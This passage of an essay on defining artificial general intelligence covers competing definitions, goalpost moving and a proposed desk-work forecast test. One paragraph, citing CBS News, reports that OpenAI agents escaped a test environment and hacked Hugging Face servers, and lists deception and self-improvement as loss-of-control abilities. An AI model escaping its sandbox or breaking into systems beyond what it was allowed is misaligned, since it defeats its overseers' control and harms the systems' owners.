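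Hassabis has moved towards Karpathy's view. In January 2026 he told Kantrowitz, in *Inside Google DeepMind’s AI Strategy*, that AGI must have all human cognitive abilities, including the creativity of Einstein or Mozart. "I'd add in physical intelligence," he said, citing elite athletes. Kantrowitz suggested that such a system would be superintelligent. Hassabis disagreed, because individual humans have done each of these things.

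Hassabis's standard for general intelligence requires a single system to match the best person in every field. No individual has done that; Einstein didn't compose like Mozart, and neither was an elite athlete. Such a system would be far more capable than any human who has ever lived, so the standard is closer to what many people call superintelligence than Hassabis admits.

### Fit the definition to the purpose

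Patel uses two definitions. The "ultimate" one, quoted in CEOInterviews' *Dwarkesh Patel on AGI definition*, requires AI to do about 98% of jobs at least as well, as quickly and as cheaply as a person. For debates about the near term, he finds it more useful to ask when AI will automate 95% of white-collar work, since robotics is slower. Miessler also defines AGI in terms of knowledge work. In *Why I Think Karpathy is Wrong on the AGI Timeline*, he argues that a definition should focus on what matters most to people, and his worry is that AI will replace knowledge workers.

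Someone who fears losing control of AI needs a narrower definition than either of these, based on abilities like improving AI, breaking into computers, deceiving people and carrying out long plans. An AI could be dangerous in these ways and still give poor tax advice. CBS News' *As AI dominates conversations, here are key terms to know* mentions that OpenAI's agents have already escaped a test environment and hacked into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anyone who expected the danger to begin only with AGI in Karpathy's sense would have assumed that such incidents were years away.

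A labour ministry cares about jobs and pay, and it could misjudge AI's effect on them by counting either whole occupations or separate tasks. Karpathy expects call centres to give AI about 80% of their work and keep people for the rest. A centre with 100 employees might then need only 20, plus a few supervisors, even though AI couldn't do the whole job. A ministry that waited for AI to master entire occupations would miss those job losses.

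Counting tasks can instead exaggerate the threat to jobs. Karpathy points out that AI has become very good at recognising things in medical images, yet the number of radiologists is growing. Patel speculates that pay in such jobs may rise until AI can do 99% of the work, because the remaining 1% limits how much gets done, and then collapse. A ministry therefore needs forecasts of employment and pay for each occupation. Amodei's definition would be a particularly bad choice, because an AI doesn't need to be smarter than Nobel Prize winners to do jobs such as answering phones.

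A robot maker cares about how reliably a machine works in unfamiliar places and how much it costs per hour. If the company heard that AGI would arrive in 2028 and didn't realise that the forecast covered only desk work, it might build a factory for household robots years too early. A definition that required AGI to do every physical job could make the company too cautious. A robot that could carry boxes around any warehouse would fall far short of that definition, but it might sell very well.

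Cognitive scientists want to know how a system learns and how its abilities fit together. Economic definitions help little with this, because a large collection of narrow programs might do most paid work without any of them understanding much. Scientific American reports Melanie Mitchell's warning that a machine with a good exam score may lack the abilities that a person with the same score would have. Alison Gopnik adds that abilities can conflict. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly but plan badly. If machines face similar trade-offs, a single score for generality would hide them.

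Choosing definitions by purpose lets people pick whatever suits them and still call it AGI. Fletcher and Vu Khan describe companies' definitions as political instruments, which draw attention to the abilities a company already sells and affect when regulators or investors ask for proof. This becomes a serious problem when a law uses the term. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, considers it impossible to write a regulation that fits every definition of AGI.

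But a law can specify the abilities it covers, as laws on driving or medicine do, so it doesn't have to fit them all. A forecaster can do the same. People would still choose definitions that favoured them, but their critics could see what they had chosen. This seems the best of the four approaches for forecasting, as long as nobody quotes the date without the definition.

### Drop the word

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, argues in a paper with Goldfeder and colleagues that human intelligence is not general. The paper's example is Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best chess player in history, who plays badly compared with an ordinary chess program. He seems good only because people compare him with other humans. People also can't navigate by echoes as bats do. On this view, humans are specialists in whatever helped their ancestors survive and overlook the countless tasks at which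 they are hopeless.

Hassabis replied in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis. Hassabis considers a brain general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny share of possible problems.

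Hassabis is describing what a brain could do with unlimited resources, while Goldfeder and colleagues are describing what it can do with the resources it has. Both have a point, but their disagreement has little effect on forecasts, because neither claim changes the date when a machine could do an accountant's job.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that specialists will beat generalists. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no learning method is better than any other on average across all possible problems. The theorem gives their argument limited support, because most possible problems have no pattern to learn, while the problems people care about have a lot in common. In simulated robot tests, the general model GPT-6 Astra beat specialised models overall but lost to the best of them at precise movements, so the best approach may depend on the task.

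Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which is AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They measure it by how quickly the AI learns, and they give no date for it.

This target would make a poor forecast question. It includes physical work and requires AI to *exceed* people at everything, so it is harder to reach than most versions of AGI. Goldfeder and colleagues criticise other definitions for requiring endless tests, but nobody could test how fast an AI learns "any" task either. They also don't specify which tasks count as useful.

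In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) object to the term on more practical grounds. They say it creates an illusion of consensus, since people who want quite different machines can all say they are working on AGI. It also lets a team that promises a general tool put off the hard decisions about who will use it and how well it must work. They would replace the single goal with many specific ones, and give more disciplines and communities a say in choosing them.

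They consider writing a better definition of AGI instead. They can't rule out that this would help, but they point out that people often like AGI as a goal because it unites the field behind one vision, which conflicts with having many goals. They also think the word attracts hype however carefully researchers define it.

Sam Altman of OpenAI has reached a similar conclusion about the word, though for different reasons. In 2024 he said he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time, and in 2025 he called it "not a super useful term", as CBS News reports. But in October 2025 he announced that OpenAI aims to build something more specific, an automated AI researcher, by March 2028.

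A defender of the vague term "AGI" could compare it to the San Francisco Bay Area as a destination. Someone driving there from New York can head west without deciding whether San Jose counts, and people start to disagree about the area's borders only when they arrive. By this reasoning, the present arguments over what counts as AGI are a sign that it is close, and the term was useful when AGI was further away.

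The comparison explains well why a loose term served researchers in 2002, but it is less helpful for forecasting in 2026. San Jose is only about an hour from San Francisco, while years or decades could separate AI that does all desk work from AI that does all physical work. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues could also reply that some of the researchers never shared the same goal. Researchers may still want the word as a rough direction, but a forecaster who gives a date has to define it precisely.

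### Whether people have moved the goalposts

People have changed the definition in both directions. Musser writes that the field used to redraw the line between people and machines after every advance, but that the leading AI companies now try to erase it.

Raising the bar was often reasonable. Deep Blue's win in 1997, for example, showed that chess was a poor test of general ability. In Musser's article, Blaise Agüera y Arcas complains about the more recent habit of treating AGI as another word for superintelligence. That habit is harder to justify, because the pioneers of AGI expected superintelligence to come later.

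Hassabis's statements show how a definition can grow. The News International's *New AGI benchmark* quotes him in February 2026: "My definition of AGI has never changed." Business Standard's *Current AI systems lack consistency, continual learning, says DeepMind CEO* reports his forecast from the same event. By autumn he expected AGI much sooner, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'* and 程's (2026) *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*.

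| When | What Hassabis required | His forecast |
|---|---|---|
| By 2024 | "Pretty much any" human cognitive task | |
| January 2026 | All human cognitive abilities, plus physical intelligence | 5 to 10 years |
| February 2026 | All human cognitive abilities, including creativity and long-term planning | 5 to 8 years |
| By October 2026 | The full range of human cognition, including original thought | 2 to 3 years |

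"Pretty much any" task and "all" abilities are different standards. In February Hassabis also proposed an "Einstein test", in which an AI that knows only what people knew in 1911 must come up with general relativity. 程 describes another version, with knowledge up to 1901 and Einstein's papers of 1905. Almost everyone alive would fail either test. A stricter standard helps Hassabis as a competitor of OpenAI, because it makes OpenAI's claims look premature. His own date for AGI has moved closer, though, so he can't be using the standard just to push the forecast back.

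Others have adopted a lower standard, most obviously by leaving out physical work. OpenAI's charter set a high standard in 2018, but Kantrowitz recalls that by late 2025 Altman wished everyone would agree AGI had "whooshed by". Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, has suggested that some models are already a kind of AGI, citing Claude's coding. Her standard is far lower than her brother Dario's.

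Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI is the clearest case of a definition of AGI that suited the person using it. In 2024 he claimed in court that GPT-4 was already a form of AGI. Microsoft's licence didn't cover AGI, so a court that agreed with him could have disrupted OpenAI's most important business deal. While that exclusion was in force, Microsoft had an incentive to deny that OpenAI's models were AGI.

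Dario Amodei repeated his definition word for word in January 2026, although his earliest date has slipped a little. In the original essay, which EDRM's *Dario Amodei’s Essay on AI, ‘Machines of Loving Grace’* (2024) dates to October 2024, he thought some of the changes could begin as early as 2026. His second essay implies 2027 at the earliest.

An interest in the outcome doesn't prove that someone changed a definition dishonestly. A fair check is to judge each new model by both the old wording and the new. If only the new wording gives the answer a company wants, the company should explain why the old one was wrong.

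### A forecast question with the choices made

A good question has to settle all of this before anyone forecasts. The one below covers desk work and would suit a labour ministry fairly well: *Will an AI system pass the following test before the end of 2030?*

| Choice | Rule |
|---|---|
| Work covered | Organisers draw 100 desk occupations at random from the official US list. An occupation's chance of selection depends on the total wages it paid in 2025. |
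| Tasks | Each occupation supplies 50 real assignments that take a professional between an hour and two weeks. Organisers keep them secret. |
| Human comparison | Professionals with at least five years' experience do the same assignments. |
| Quality and reliability | Clients decide which work they would accept without corrections, and don't know who did it. In at least 90 occupations, the AI's acceptance rate is at most 10 percentage points below the professionals' rate. |
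| Cost | In each of those occupations, running the AI costs no more than the professionals' pay. |
| One system | The same version does everything. It may use other software, but nobody may adjust it between occupations. |
| Learning | A tenth of the assignments depend on something the client taught the AI a week earlier in a separate session. |
| Human help | Clients may answer questions, as they would for a professional. Nobody else may help. |
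| Existence or use | The developer must submit the system for testing but doesn't have to sell it. |
| Judge | An independent institute runs the test every year, with funding in place before the question opens. |
| Slowdowns | If a law or an agreed pause prevents a pass, the answer is still "no". |

The margin of 10 points allows for chance. Suppose the AI were exactly as good as the professionals, and clients accepted 90% of the work from both. Without the margin, the AI would score lower than the professionals in about 43 of the 100 occupations by chance. With it, the AI would fail in only about three.

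The test would be expensive but affordable. If the 5,000 assignments took professionals two days each on average, at $500 a day, their pay would come to $5 million.

A companion question could add 100 physical occupations under the same rules, counting the robot's cost and testing it in workplaces it has never seen. A system would have to pass both the original and the physical occupations, so a consistent forecaster couldn't give the companion question a higher probability than the original. The difference between a forecaster's two dates would show how long they expect robots to lag. Someone worried about loss of control could replace the occupations with AI research and computer security.

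Even this question leaves out some of what people do at work. A hospital manager may spend years earning the trust of staff, and a two-week assignment would hardly test that. Organisers could set assignments that last a year, but developers would probably have replaced the model by the time the results were in.
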